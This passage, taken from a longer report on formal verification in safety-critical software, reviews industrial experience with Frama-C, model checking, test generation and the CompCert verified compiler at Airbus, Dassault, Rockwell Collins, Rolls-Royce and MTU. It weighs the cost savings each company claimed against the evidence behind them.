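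It is evidence of automation, though, and the presentation contains no cost figure. The closest it comes is stating that the projects kept to their schedules. The authority had accepted the projects' plans, but the developments were not finished, and the presenters promised complete lessons later. Airbus had by then made the process mandatory for all new in-house avionics products. It would be unlikely to do that if developers were finding the method slower than testing, but the size of any saving can't be inferred from the decision.

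Each developer took a 12-day course before starting. For 60 people, that is 720 working days, or a little over three person-years. This was in addition to what Airbus spent building the languages and tools and supporting the projects with specialists. Some modules needed more design effort and rework than expected because developers had trouble turning informal requirements into formal ones.

According to the presentation, developers also sometimes wrote the code before the contract. If a programmer writes `return lo` where the limiter should return `hi`, and then bases the contract on the code, the contract will contain the same mistake and the proof will succeed. Proof is useful only if the contract comes from the requirements. Airbus proposed stricter process checks and better review checklists.

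### A smaller company tries the same tools

*An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (Dordowsky, 2015) describes how ESG, a medium-sized company in Munich, tried to prove code that it had already written and that the German military authority had accepted. The code ran in a sensor that assists military helicopter pilots. The study's full title calls the project DO-178C compliant, but ESG had developed the code under DO-178B, at level D.

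Dordowsky chose four functions that monitor the sensor's temperature. Two probes measure it, and the software averages their readings unless they differ too much. It tolerates two such disagreements in a row before it reports an error. He translated the existing English requirements into ACSL and ran Frama-C with Alt-Ergo, the combination that Airbus later adopted. Each claim in the table is a small statement that the tool must prove.

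| Function | Claims | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the working condition | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Check the temperature | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Convert voltages to temperatures | 237 | 221 | 16 |
| Read the voltages | Tool could not analyse the code | – | – |

The tool proved 243 of 265 claims, or 92%. That figure is close to Airbus's but not comparable, because Airbus counts whole functions and Dordowsky did not completely prove any of his four. DO-333 allows an applicant to explain a failed claim instead of proving it, and he could explain seven of the 22. The prover timed out on the other 15, and he did not have time to investigate why.

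Several features of the code caused trouble:

- **Memory between calls.** An ACSL contract describes one call of a function. The temperature check depends on how many earlier readings disagreed, much as the Confirmator depends on earlier cycles. The count was in a variable that the contract could not refer to, so Dordowsky had to add a copy of it solely for the proof and keep the two in step.
- **Inputs that arrive during the call.** The function got its temperatures by calling another function, so no values existed when it started. A contract's cases depend on the values at the start. He had to rewrite them in another form, and lost the simple automatic checks that the cases were complete and did not overlap.
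- **Repeated requirements.** To prove what a function did through the functions it called, he had to copy parts of their contracts into its own. A later change to one function would then mean editing several contracts.
- **Mathematics.** The formula for the probes' temperature uses an exponential, which that version of the tool did not support. He replaced it with a series of straight lines, and the proof attempt timed out.
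- **Hardware access.** The function that reads the voltages used extensions to C that are specific to one compiler, and the tool could not process them.

The attempt found errors in the requirements but none in the code. The English text was inaccurate about how many disagreements the software tolerates, and ambiguous about what temperature it should record after a lasting disagreement. The code was right in both cases. The text also did not say that the function must leave a shared variable unchanged in certain cases, so a programmer could have changed the variable and still complied. ESG had already gained acceptance for this software, so the exercise supports the argument that writing requirements formally exposes mistakes that reviews miss.

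Dordowsky recommended using ACSL and Frama-C only for the parts of highly critical software that need extra scrutiny, and only with the help of an experienced consultant. The annotations were about as long as the code, or longer, and even his simple example needed some of ACSL's more advanced features.

Airbus had the money to solve several of these problems in its own tools. Its DCSL language can express the order in which a function calls others or reads hardware, and its compiler generates the extra variables that Dordowsky wrote by hand. Airbus also applied the process to new software, so its developers could design functions with proof in mind. Dordowsky likewise proposed designing for proof in future projects, with rules that functions should keep less internal state, receive their inputs as parameters and call fewer layers of other functions. To apply those rules to the temperature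 monitor, ESG would have had to restructure and reverify code that the authority had already accepted.

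## Dassault Aviation, Rockwell Collins and Rolls-Royce: formal analysis alongside testing

Airbus reorganised its design and unit verification around proof. Other companies have kept their tests and used formal analysis for narrower jobs. Dassault Aviation automated an analysis that its engineers had done by hand. Rockwell Collins used formal analysis to look for errors in design models and to generate tests, and Rolls-Royce took part in a trial of test generation.

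### Robustness analysis at Dassault Aviation

Since 2004, a group at Dassault has experimented with formal analysis of the flight control software in its Falcon business jets. Moy and Ledinot report that a qualified code generator produces the C code from a graphical model, and that the units they analyse average about 50,000 lines.

The model contains a few hundred assertions, statements that must hold whenever the software runs. About 90% of typical assertions are simple ranges, often on values that the model passes to a library function. For example, a table of lift against angle of attack might only have entries from −10 to 30 degrees. The software is robust in this sense if no input, including a reading from a failed sensor, can break an assertion.

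Dassault's integration tests exercise the control laws with a pilot or real hardware in the loop. The company had never run tests designed to break internal assertions, because it judged that they would be costly and inconclusive. Instead, control engineers argued by hand, for every release, that neither normal nor abnormal inputs could violate an assertion. Design rules for the model, which a purpose-built checker enforced, made this feasible.

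#### Ranges first, proof for the rest

Dassault automated the argument with two analysers that share results on the Frama-C platform. The first, value analysis, is a form of abstract interpretation that computes with ranges. Engineers cover abnormal inputs by widening the input ranges.

Suppose an airspeed reading is normally between 0 and 400 knots, and the engineer widens this range to between −10,000 and 10,000 to allow for a faulty sensor. The program first limits the reading to between 0 and 400, then divides it by four and uses the result as an index into a table with positions 0 to 100. The index therefore stays between 0 and 100 whatever the sensor reading, and the assertion holds. The engineer doesn't have to write contracts for the functions along the way. The analyser accounts for floating-point rounding and also checks for overflow and other run-time errors.

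Value analysis proved about 85% of the assertions. It can fail to prove a true assertion because it tracks the range of each value but not how values are related. For example, a program might blend two sensor readings, a and b, with the formula wa + (1 − w)b, where the weight w is between 0 and 1. If both readings are between 0 and 100, so is the blend. Value analysis computes a range of 0 to 100 for each of the two products, so its range for their sum goes up to 200.

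The second analyser uses deductive proof, the method that Airbus applies to its contracts, and works with the formula itself. Since a and b are at most 100, the blend is at most 100w + 100(1 − w) = 100, ignoring rounding. Dassault proved the remaining 15% of assertions this way. Engineers can also state such a bound as an extra assertion on the blending function, so that value analysis can use the narrower range afterwards. Moy and Ledinot call finding these assertions the critical issue, because it takes deep knowledge of both the model and abstract interpretation.

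#### When the setup pays for itself

An expert in static analysis, working with an expert on the model, needs about a person-month to write the analysis script and tune the extra assertions. After that, the team that verifies the models can rerun the analysis on its own until the algorithms change substantially and the assertions need revisiting. The manual analysis took about a person-month for every release.

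If each rerun takes r person-months and changes to the algorithms force k repeats of the whole setup, the saving after n releases is:

n(1 − r) − (1 + k) person-months

Moy and Ledinot put the gain at roughly a person-month per release, which implies that r is close to zero. The automated analysis then breaks even on the first release and saves about nine person-months over ten, or seven if two changes each force a complete repeat. If a rerun took a quarter of a month, the analysis would save 6.5 person-months over ten releases with no repeats. The calculation leaves out the cost of training or hiring the expert.

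These savings are relative to human analysis, not to testing. Moy and Ledinot could not compare the cost of formal verification with past testing costs because the company had never done those tests, so the case doesn't show that proof is cheaper than testing. The savings are also small for software of this size. At the rate Camus and Dion quote for level B software, 16 person-years per 10,000 lines, developing 50,000 lines would take 80 person-years.

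Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, write that Dassault used Frama-C to replace integration robustness testing. Moy and Ledinot first describe the work the same way, which partly invites this reading, but they then explain that the tests had never existed. Bernardi and colleagues also cite Moy and Ledinot's article as one of two sources for typical savings of 30–50% from formal verification, but the article gives no such percentage.

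### Design errors at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins, an American avionics manufacturer that became part of Collins Aerospace in 2018, used model checkers to find mistakes in designs. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) describes an early experiment on the mode logic of a flight guidance system. The mode logic determines, for instance, whether the autopilot should hold an altitude or climb to a new one. The aim was to find out how effectively formal methods could capture and validate requirements.

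To use model checking on ordinary projects, Rockwell Collins needed a way to analyse the models its engineers already drew. In a 2010 article, Miller, Whalen and Cofer describe a translator, built with the University of Minnesota, that converts models from popular commercial tools into the input languages of several model checkers and theorem provers. Engineers could keep working in Simulink, and different checkers could analyse the same model.

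Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) gives figures for the window manager of a cockpit display system. This software decides which application, such as the map or the crew alerts, appears on which part of which screen. The Simulink model had 16,117 blocks and more than 10^37 reachable states. A model checker can cover that many only because it represents huge sets of states with compact formulas instead of visiting each state. The team checked 573 properties, found and corrected 98 errors in early design models, and knew of no errors discovered in the field.

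Using a model checker in this way carries little commercial risk. If the company still does all its usual reviews and tests, it claims no certification credit for the model checker, so it doesn't have to qualify the tool and loses nothing in certification if the tool turns out to be unsuitable. The saving comes from finding errors before they cause rework. Rockwell Collins didn't estimate how much money this saved, which would have meant estimating when somebody would otherwise have found each of the 98 errors. Catching an error that the next day's simulation would have exposed saves far less than catching one that would have survived until testing on the aircraft. The display software also went through the normal certification process, so its clean record in the field can't be credited to model checking alone.

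### NASA's DO-333 case studies

A company can use formal analysis to find errors early without the authorities' agreement, but it needs their agreement to claim credit for the analysis. In 2012, shortly after DO-333 appeared, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show what the evidence for such credit might look like. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins led the work. They wrote for both applicants and certification authorities, because NASA expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 contained.

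The three case studies apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system. They focus on the verification objectives in section 6 of DO-178C, which covers reviews, analyses and tests of everything from requirements to object code. NASA describes the results as evidence that "could be used to satisfy" those objectives and says the studies do not represent a complete certification effort. They are worked examples that no authority had to accept or reject for a real aircraft.

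NASA's summary doesn't report hours or training costs, or compare formal analysis with testing on the same system. The studies can help a company decide what evidence to prepare, but they don't show whether preparing it would be cheaper than testing.

### How a model checker writes a test

To generate a test, engineers use a model checker to try to prove a claim they expect to be false, such as that the program can never reach a certain branch. If the branch is reachable, the checker produces a counterexample with inputs that reach it, and engineers use those inputs in the test.

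One tool that can do this for C code is CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker. According to an interview published by ETAPS (2025), a group of European software conferences, CBMC converts the program into a large logical formula that describes its behaviour down to individual bits, but only up to a fixed bound on execution. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula. In the limiter that keeps x between lo and hi, an engineer could insert an assertion that always fails just before `return hi`. CBMC might produce the counterexample x = 11, lo = 0 and hi = 10. If it found no counterexample, the line would be unreachable within the bound.

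Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues (2015) used a similar idea to close gaps in structural coverage. They connected RapiCover, which measures coverage, to FShell, which generates inputs. FShell finds inputs that would run the code the existing tests missed, and the engineer uses them to diagnose the gap and write new tests.

Inputs found this way can't replace requirements-based tests, because the code doesn't show whether a result is correct. Either someone has to work out the correct result from the requirement, or the generator has to start from the requirement.

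#### The Rockwell Collins savings

In slides from January 2014, Slind describes how Rockwell Collins used model checking to generate tests for its onboard maintenance and crew alerting systems. Bernardi and colleagues report that such systems have thousands of test cases, and that writing fewer of them by hand "can provide savings in the range of hundreds of person-days".

The source they cite for this figure is a conference talk, not a paper. In the abstract of *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods* (Wagner, 2019), a Collins researcher promises an experience report on using open-source model checkers to automate peer reviews and test generation for crew alerting, flight controls and synoptics (diagrams of the aircraft's systems for the crew). The abstract includes no figure for savings, no controlled comparison and no account of how effort was measured. "Hundreds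 of person-days" is therefore best read as a second-hand estimate of what is possible on a large system.

A more specific claim comes from Wagner's colleague Darren Cofer, again without a method. Cofer (2019), in *FM@Collins*, lists three tools:

| Area | What the tool automates | First use for certification | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew alerting | Design review and test generation | September 2018 | $1.5 million on a programme called M170 |
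| Flight controls | Design review and test generation | Expected in 2020 | None given |
| Aircraft health monitoring | Review of generated code, using CBMC | Expected in 2020 | None given |

If an engineer's day costs the company between $1,000 and $2,000, the $1.5 million saving equals 750 to 1,500 person-days. That is consistent with the figure reported in the talk, but the two claims come from the same company and may concern the same tool, so they don't corroborate each other. Cofer doesn't give the programme's total cost or say whether the saving was measured against an earlier project or an estimate, or whether it accounts for the cost of building the tool.

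Still, this saving is claimed for a tool already in use on a real programme. Cofer also explains why the company built a separate tool for each area. He planned to base further tools on specifications that engineers in each area already write, and to adapt a standard set of analysis engines to them. Unlike Airbus's engineers, they then don't have to learn a new contract language. The approach is less general, and each new area needs its own tool.

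Cofer expected formal methods to eliminate "some, but not all" testing. He said the real reason to use them was to cut costs, mainly by automating reviews and tests that people find tedious and do badly. The company was also careful about how it presented the idea internally. Collins Aerospace's *Injecting Formal Methods into the Mainstream* (2019) lists "automated test case generation" and "qualified tools" among its "code words" for formal methods.

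### The Rolls-Royce trial

The trial involving Rolls-Royce is better documented. Rapita Systems began the 15-month project in January 2016 with Rolls-Royce, the engineering firm Altran and the University of Oxford (Bryan, 2017, *Automating test generation with AUTOSAC*). Engineers write each function's low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions in the Ada subset SPARK, and CBMC generates tests from them (Sun, Brain and colleagues, 2017, *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*).

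The generator leaves out the function's body to keep the tests independent of the code. It lets the inputs take any value that their types and the preconditions allow, and the outputs any value that satisfies the postconditions. It then lists the situations that the tests should cover. For each one, it adds a claim that the situation never occurs, which Sun and colleagues call a trap property, and every counterexample to that claim is a test.

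Their example is a function that adds two numbers, M and N, each between 0 and 10, and caps the result at 10. The requirement distinguishes sums up to 10 from larger ones. The generator goes further and separates sums below, equal to and above 10, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. In each case, the result could be equal to, greater than or less than the required value, which makes nine situations. Six of them contradict the requirement, so CBMC finds no counterexample. The other three produce tests such as these:

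| Situation | M | N | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum below 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum equal to 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum above 10 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

If the programmer forgot the cap, the third test would fail. But if the code returned 10 for a sum of 9, all three would pass. The method therefore has an optional tolerance that adds tests at a set distance on either side of the boundary. A tolerance of 1 would add tests with sums of 9 and 11, and the test with a sum of 9 would expose the mistake.

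For requirements with several conditions, the generator starts with MC/DC and then splits each condition at its boundary. The requirement "M ≥ 0 and N ≤ 1000" needs three tests for MC/DC. Under Sun and colleagues' rules, splitting the conditions raises this to eight: four in which both conditions hold, two in which only the first fails and two in which only the second fails.

When a test runs, the test program checks the function's result against the postcondition, so nobody has to calculate the expected value. The main commercial attraction is that a company can keep its existing process, because the generated tests are ordinary scripts that engineers can read, edit and review like handwritten ones. Sun and colleagues argue that few companies consider replacing tests with proof, because of its perceived cost and the difficulty of qualifying the tools. If engineers review every generated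 test, the generator should not need qualification.

#### Eleven subprograms

The partners tried the method on two existing Ada components from Rolls-Royce, one for health monitoring and the other for a temperature sensor. They separated the components from the surrounding code, added SPARK contracts and measured how many statements the generated tests executed. The tests executed every statement in ten of the eleven subprograms and 68.75% of the statements in the other. Sun and colleagues attribute such gaps to contracts that needed refining and to converting the contracts from Ada to C, which was necessary because CBMC could not read Ada.

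Full statement coverage from requirements alone is a good result, but Sun and colleagues don't report decision coverage or MC/DC, although their tools could measure both. They also didn't plant faults in the code to see whether the tests would find them. Because the contracts were written after the code, they could repeat its mistakes, as at Airbus.

The method also leaves out some tests that DO-178C requires. The generator assumes that the preconditions hold, so it never produces an input that violates one. Engineers have to write those robustness tests themselves.

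Sun and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method "significantly" reduces human effort, but they did not measure effort in the trial. They did not record how long it took to write the contracts or review the tests, and no second team wrote tests by hand for comparison. They describe the toolchain as a candidate for reducing verification costs at Rolls-Royce, so the results come from a trial, not from routine use.

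#### Two days per function

The potential saving depends on how long manual tests take. Sun and colleagues estimate, from their experience in the field rather than project records, that writing, debugging and reviewing tests against low-level requirements takes an average of two days per function. Several of them worked for companies that develop avionics or sell testing tools, so they were well placed to judge this, but some also had an interest in the new method.

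They apply the estimate of two days per function to a project with 250,000 lines of code and an average of 25 lines per function, and arrive at 50 person-years. That total is too low for these inputs. The project would have 10,000 functions, which would take 20,000 days, or about 91 person-years at 220 working days a year. A total of 50 person-years would require an average of 1.1 days per function.

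Either figure is an upper limit on what test generation could save, because the time needed to write and review each function's contract, review the generated tests and add any missing ones must be subtracted from the manual testing time. If that work took half a day per function, the saving would be 1.5 days per function at the higher estimate and 0.6 days at the lower one, or about 68 and 27 person-years for the whole project. Half a day seems more than enough for a function like the capped addition, but it could easily be too little for Dordowsky's temperature monitor, where the annotations were at least as long as the code.

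## CompCert: certification credit for a formally verified compiler

Tests on the target computer check the compiler as well as the source code, so a company that replaces them with proofs needs some other reason to trust its compiler. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved that the code it generates behaves as the C program specifies. Xavier Leroy of Inria, a French computer science institute, and his colleagues first released it in 2008. AbsInt, a German company that makes analysis tools, has sold it since 2015.

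Ordinary compilers have bugs. The CompCert manual cites Yang and colleagues, who tested compilers with randomly generated C programs for two and a half years and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

### Why level A projects turn optimisation off

To be qualified for level A software, a compiler must meet TQL-1, which requires development records that vendors of ordinary compilers don't supply. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, by Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, describes how Airbus managed without these records.

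Airbus engineers drew the flight control laws as SCADE diagrams, and an in-house qualified generator turned each diagram into C. The C was a long sequence of fragments from a library of standard symbols, such as additions, filters and delays. Airbus had bought the compiler and didn't know its inner workings, so qualifying it was not viable. Checking all the machine code after every compilation would have been too slow and expensive.

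With optimisation off, however, the compiler translated each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers tested each pattern once, with MC/DC, and then only had to check automatically that every symbol in the compiled program matched a tested pattern.

The disadvantage is slow code, because the code for each symbol loads its inputs from memory and stores its result there. Computing a + b + c takes eight instructions. The processor loads a and b, adds them and stores the sum, then loads the sum and c, adds them and stores the total. An optimising compiler can keep the values in registers, which are small storage locations inside the processor, and may need only the two additions. But the instructions for an addition then depend on what comes before and after it, so there are no fixed patterns to test.

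### What the theorem guarantees

CompCert's main theorem, called semantic preservation, is that if CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, the assembly code behaves in a way the C program allows. Behaviour here means what an outsider can observe: the program's inputs and outputs, including its reads and writes of hardware devices, and whether and how it ends. For the ground spoiler function, the compiled program would read the same sensors and send the same commands in the same order as the C program.

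The theorem gives the compiler some freedom. C does not specify whether a program evaluates `f()` or `g()` first in `f() + g()`, so CompCert may choose either order. C also places no limits on what happens after certain errors, such as writing to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might then finish normally or jump to a meaningless address, and the theorem would hold in both cases. The user therefore has to show separately that the source code contains no such errors, for example with Astrée, the analyser that Airbus uses for run-time errors.

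If a sound tool has proved that every behaviour of the C program meets some requirement, the theorem implies that the assembly code meets it too. Airbus's unit proofs need this link. But the theorem covers only behaviour observable from outside the program, so it does not cover the value that a limiter returns to another part of the same program.

Airbus and CompCert's developers solved this with annotations, as *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) explains. An annotation in the C code formally counts as printing the values of some variables, so the theorem guarantees that those values are the same in the compiled program. It produces no machine instructions, only a comment that records where each value is kept. Annotations at the start and end of a symbol therefore extend the guarantee to that symbol's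 inputs and results.

#### How the developers proved it

CompCert translates C into assembly code in 15 passes, each with its own proof. A typical proof works up from small pieces of a program to larger ones. For example, the proof that a pass translates a + b correctly assumes that the pass translates a and b correctly, then shows that it also translates the addition correctly. Combining the 15 proofs proves that the whole sequence translates correctly.

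The developers wrote the proof with Coq (now called Rocq), a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) reports that the proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years.

CompCert's developers did not have to prove every algorithm. Deciding which values to keep in registers is hard, so CompCert uses unproved code to do it and then checks the result with a proved checker. Simulink users save work in the same way with Code Inspector, but CompCert's checker is also proved.

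### What the proof leaves out

By the manual's estimate, the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. The table lists the gaps and the other evidence that Leroy and his co-authors, or later users, have proposed to fill them.

| Part of the process | Proved? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing, which inserts shared files and expands abbreviations | No | Test suite; coding rules that limit what programmers use |
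| Parsing | Yes | – |
| Type-checking and first simplifications | No | Test suite; comparing the simplified program with the original |
| Translation to assembly code, including all optimisations | Yes | – |
| Writing out the assembly text, assembling and linking | No | Valex, a tool that compares the finished program with CompCert's internal version |
| The mathematical definitions of C and of the processor's instructions | Assumed | Running test programs on an interpreter derived from the definition of C |
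| Execution time and memory use | No | Separate analysis tools |
| The processor itself | No | Tests on the target |

The unproved parts have contained bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, found that CompCert had generated wrong code for some memory copies on four kinds of processor, including PowerPC, which the Airbus experiments used. The assembler accepted the code. In a modified version of CompCert, the step that prints assembly text wrote "nand" instructions as "and", which inverts the result. Developers found that bug by compiling random programs.

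Valex should catch a misprinted instruction, because it checks the instructions in the finished program against the ones CompCert selected. In 2018 it worked only for PowerPC.

Monniaux and Boulmé worry less about Coq. Its developers have found one critical bug a year on average, but an error in CompCert would go unnoticed only if it happened to trigger such a bug and also escaped inspection and testing. A mismatch between tools is harder to dismiss. A proof tool such as Frama-C has its own interpretation of C, and if this differs from CompCert's, the conclusion about the machine code can be wrong even though each proof is correct. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, gave this as a reason for not relying on CompCert. He preferred to compile with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and prove that its output matched the source.

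Even with these gaps, the difference from ordinary compilers is large. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and, by early 2011, could find no wrong-code errors in its development version.

### The Airbus experiments of 2011 and 2012

Airbus wanted to know how much speed it could recover by optimising code with CompCert. The measure was worst-case execution time (WCET), a calculated upper limit on how long a piece of software can take to run. Each flight control task must fit within a fixed time slot, even in the worst case. An AbsInt tool computed the limits from the compiled program and a detailed model of the processor.

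In 2011, Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a prototype close to real flight control software. They compared CompCert with three settings of Airbus's usual compiler, which they don't name for confidentiality. The changes are relative to that compiler with optimisation off.

| Compiler | WCET | Code size | Cache reads | Cache writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% | −65.1% |
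| Usual compiler, optimised except for its use of registers | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% | +23.4% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimised | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% | −76.6% |

CompCert achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in worst-case execution time (WCET) available from full optimisation. Nearly all the gain came from keeping values in registers. Unlike the usual compiler, CompCert came with a proof that its optimisations were correct.

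The second experiment was larger and more realistic. It used about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight control program, and compared CompCert with the usual compiler configured as in a real project. CompCert reduced average WCET per task by 10.6% and code size by 13.8%. The WCET reduction was only 3.8% for the slowest modules, mainly because they spend much of their time waiting for hardware. In a few cases the usual compiler did better.

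Bedin França and colleagues do not explain why the reduction in code size was so much smaller than in 2011. The annotations may be part of the reason, since they forced CompCert to preserve every symbol's inputs and outputs, including intermediate results it might otherwise have removed.

These measurements were made on realistic software with the tools that Airbus used on its projects, so they are better evidence than exists for most of the savings claimed for other methods. CompCert's developers helped write both papers, but the papers also report where CompCert did worse. However, in both experiments CompCert compiled only the generated code, and the usual compiler handled the rest.

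The experiments also measured performance, not the cost of verification. A 10.6% reduction would cut a WCET of 9 milliseconds to about 8. That may let Airbus add functions to a computer or keep an older processor in use, but it doesn't reduce the time engineers spend on checking. Optimisation also created a problem for them by removing the fixed patterns their low-cost checks relied on. According to the 2011 paper, the development team had to be able to code and verify a million-line program within a few days, so they could not replace those checks with manual work.

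Bedin França and colleagues proposed proving the source code with tools such as Caveat or Frama-C and using CompCert's theorem for the step to object code. They expected qualifying CompCert to be "very arduous". As an alternative, they considered using its proof in additional analyses without qualifying the whole compiler.

### Leroy's doubts in 2014

Leroy discussed the industry's reaction in a 2014 talk, *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?* Avionics engineers were not impressed by the argument that proof gives stronger guarantees than testing, because their software had no known flaws. They were more interested in spending less on unit tests, retesting faster after a change, and running faster code. They also asked for a certification plan. Leroy said that formal verification is not certification, and a Coq proof did not count as a plan.

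He called the value of CompCert's proof for qualification a "very hypothetical question", because nobody had tried to qualify a C compiler and it "might not be economically viable". The proof would save a lot of work. The qualifiers would not have to examine the intermediate languages, the translation algorithms or the optimisations, which are hard to test because they depend on the surrounding code. They would still have to deal with several other matters:

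- **The definitions.** The proof relies on mathematical definitions of C and of the processor's instructions. Leroy thought that testing an executable version of them was the most plausible way to check them.
- **The handwritten parts.** Many of these had no precise specification to prove or test them against.
- **The path from proof to program.** Coq translates the proved compiler into OCaml, another programming language, and a second compiler turns that into the program people run. Leroy expected authorities to find the translation "highly suspect" and thought somebody would probably have to review the resulting OCaml by hand. There was a helpful precedent for the second compiler, since SCADE's KCG had passed level A qualification with a simplified version of it.

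Some of DO-178C's expectations also fit badly with proofs. A compiler could add an unused routine to every program and still satisfy semantic preservation, but DO-178C requires applicants to find object code that does not trace to the source. The standard also expects development and verification to be separate activities, preferably done by different people, whereas mathematicians usually define something and immediately prove facts about it.

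### Diesel generators for nuclear plants

CompCert first earned certification credit in the nuclear industry. The German company MTU makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators when a nuclear plant loses its electricity supply. A digital controller starts the engine and keeps it at the right speed. Its software must meet IEC 60880, an international standard for the most safety-critical software in nuclear plants.

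*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) explains why MTU was dissatisfied with its old compiler. New bugs kept appearing, and for each one engineers had to judge whether it affected them and sometimes change the code and the review checklists. Once the supplier stopped standard support for that version, MTU had to either pay the supplier to check whether newly found bugs were also in the old version or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite, and both options were expensive.

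MTU divided the qualification of its new toolchain into three parts: preprocessing, compilation, and assembling and linking. For preprocessing, it used a test suite and strict coding rules that limited programmers to the features the suite tested. For compilation, it relied on CompCert's correctness proof and added tests for what the proof didn't cover. It used Valex to check assembling and linking. MTU also used Astrée to show that the source code contained none of the errors that would make the proof inapplicable.

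The switch required little rewriting. MTU changed one related piece of source code, adapted its build files and wrote some interrupt handling in assembly language. Worst-case processor load was about 28% lower and stack memory use about 40% lower. As at Airbus, the comparison was with an ordinary compiler with optimisation off, so much of the gain comes from being able to use optimisation. Kästner and colleagues, who include AbsInt and MTU staff, give no figure for the cost of the qualification or for any savings on bug assessment.

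This success helped less in aviation than it might seem to. MTU's qualification strategy had three supports, one of which was a good record of use, but Bedin França and colleagues had written that such experience is not acceptable evidence for a development tool used on highly critical flight software.

### The ATR qualification in 2026

According to a March 2026 announcement on CompCert's website, the compiler has been qualified for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprop aircraft. The announcement presents this as the first time an applicant could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler on critical avionics software. AbsInt developed the qualification with guidance from Airbus, work described on the website as "a huge effort".

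The announcement came 15 years after the first Airbus experiment. If the ATR computer was the first to earn this kind of credit, the saving in object-code tracing that Brahmi and colleagues described in 2018 took several more years to secure. In the meantime, companies could use CompCert if they tested the object code as they would with any other compiler. IRISA, a research institute in Rennes, lists flight control navigation among CompCert's earlier commercial uses.

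Little else about the qualification is public. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) doesn't give the tool qualification level, the software's assurance level, the authority that accepted the evidence, the cost or the hours spent. If the software is level A and the applicant qualified CompCert as a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, the tool qualification level would be TQL-1. No technical paper on the qualification seems to have appeared. Blazy's conference talk *Building trust* (2026) also describes CompCert as qualified for safety-critical avionics, but she is one of its developers.

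#### What the credit removes

AbsInt says the credit supports the objective of showing that properties verified on the source code still hold for the object code, even after optimisation. Formal verification of the source code can then replace "certain" tests of the object code against low-level requirements, including robustness tests.

A company that has proved a function such as the limiter could therefore cite CompCert's qualification evidence instead of studying the compiler's output or keeping some unit tests.

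A company that still verifies the limiter by testing would gain much less. It could optimise its code with more confidence and might have less work tracing object code to source, but it would still need the unit tests. The credit is therefore most useful to a company like Airbus, which already proves nearly all its new C functions.

Even Airbus would still need its integration tests and the separate analyses of execution time, memory use and run-time errors.

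#### Who can reuse the work

Anyone, including a competitor, can download CompCert's source code and proofs and rerun the whole proof. AbsInt's *Factsheet CompCert C Compiler* says that research use is free. But an authority needs to see more than the proof. AbsInt puts the rest of its evidence for avionics in its Qualification Support Kit, which the company says reduces certification effort and cost.

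The kit should let later customers avoid much of the "huge effort", but they will not inherit the ATR approval, because each project must claim a tool's qualification separately. AbsInt did not specify in its announcement which processors or versions of CompCert the kit covers. The developers release one or two versions a year, so a company that wants a newer version will need evidence for the changes.

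AbsInt can now spread the cost of qualification over many customers, which addresses part of Leroy's doubt about whether it would pay for itself. The answer depends on how many companies buy the kit and how much testing they then drop, and AbsInt has published neither figure.

### Extending the chain from diagram to machine code

CompCert compiles C, but many control engineers draw a diagram and generate the C from it. Framatome, which makes control systems for nuclear reactors, combines CompCert with a separate check on its code generator. Kreckel and Bérard explain in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* that a checker compares the generated C with the diagram before CompCert compiles the code. The checker confirms that both contain the same blocks and connections, and that every block runs after the blocks that supply its inputs.

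Framatome's generated code can contain thousands of small copying operations in a row. CompCert's output for these was about twice as large and slow as GCC's. Bérard added a proved optimisation that merges neighbouring copies. In tests with code for a reactor protection system, the optimisation made those sections 1.9 times smaller and faster, about the same as GCC's. It also replaced some of the unproved memory-copying code, where Monniaux and Boulmé had reported a bug.

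Researchers have gone further with Vélus, a formally verified compiler for part of Lustre, one of the languages from which SCADE's notation descends. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, Vélus produces one of CompCert's intermediate languages directly and so avoids CompCert's unproved handling of C text. For a function such as the Confirmator, which waits for a steady wheel signal, the two compilers' proofs together would cover the whole translation from Lustre equations to assembly code. KCG's users rely instead on evidence of how its vendor built and tested the generator. Vélus remains a research project, and a company that wanted credit for it would have to produce most of the kinds of evidence that CompCert needed beyond its proof.

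## How large the total savings are and why adoption stayed partial

Whether a tool such as KCG or CompCert pays for itself depends on how often a company uses it and on who bears the cost of qualifying it. Over n releases of a product, the net saving is:

n(m − t) − (a + q)

Here m is the cost of doing the work by hand for one release, and t is the cost of the same work with the tool, including any annual licence. The upfront costs are a, for adoption (training, new procedures and converting existing designs), and q, the user's share of the cost of qualification. The company breaks even once the number of releases, n, reaches (a + q) / (m − t).

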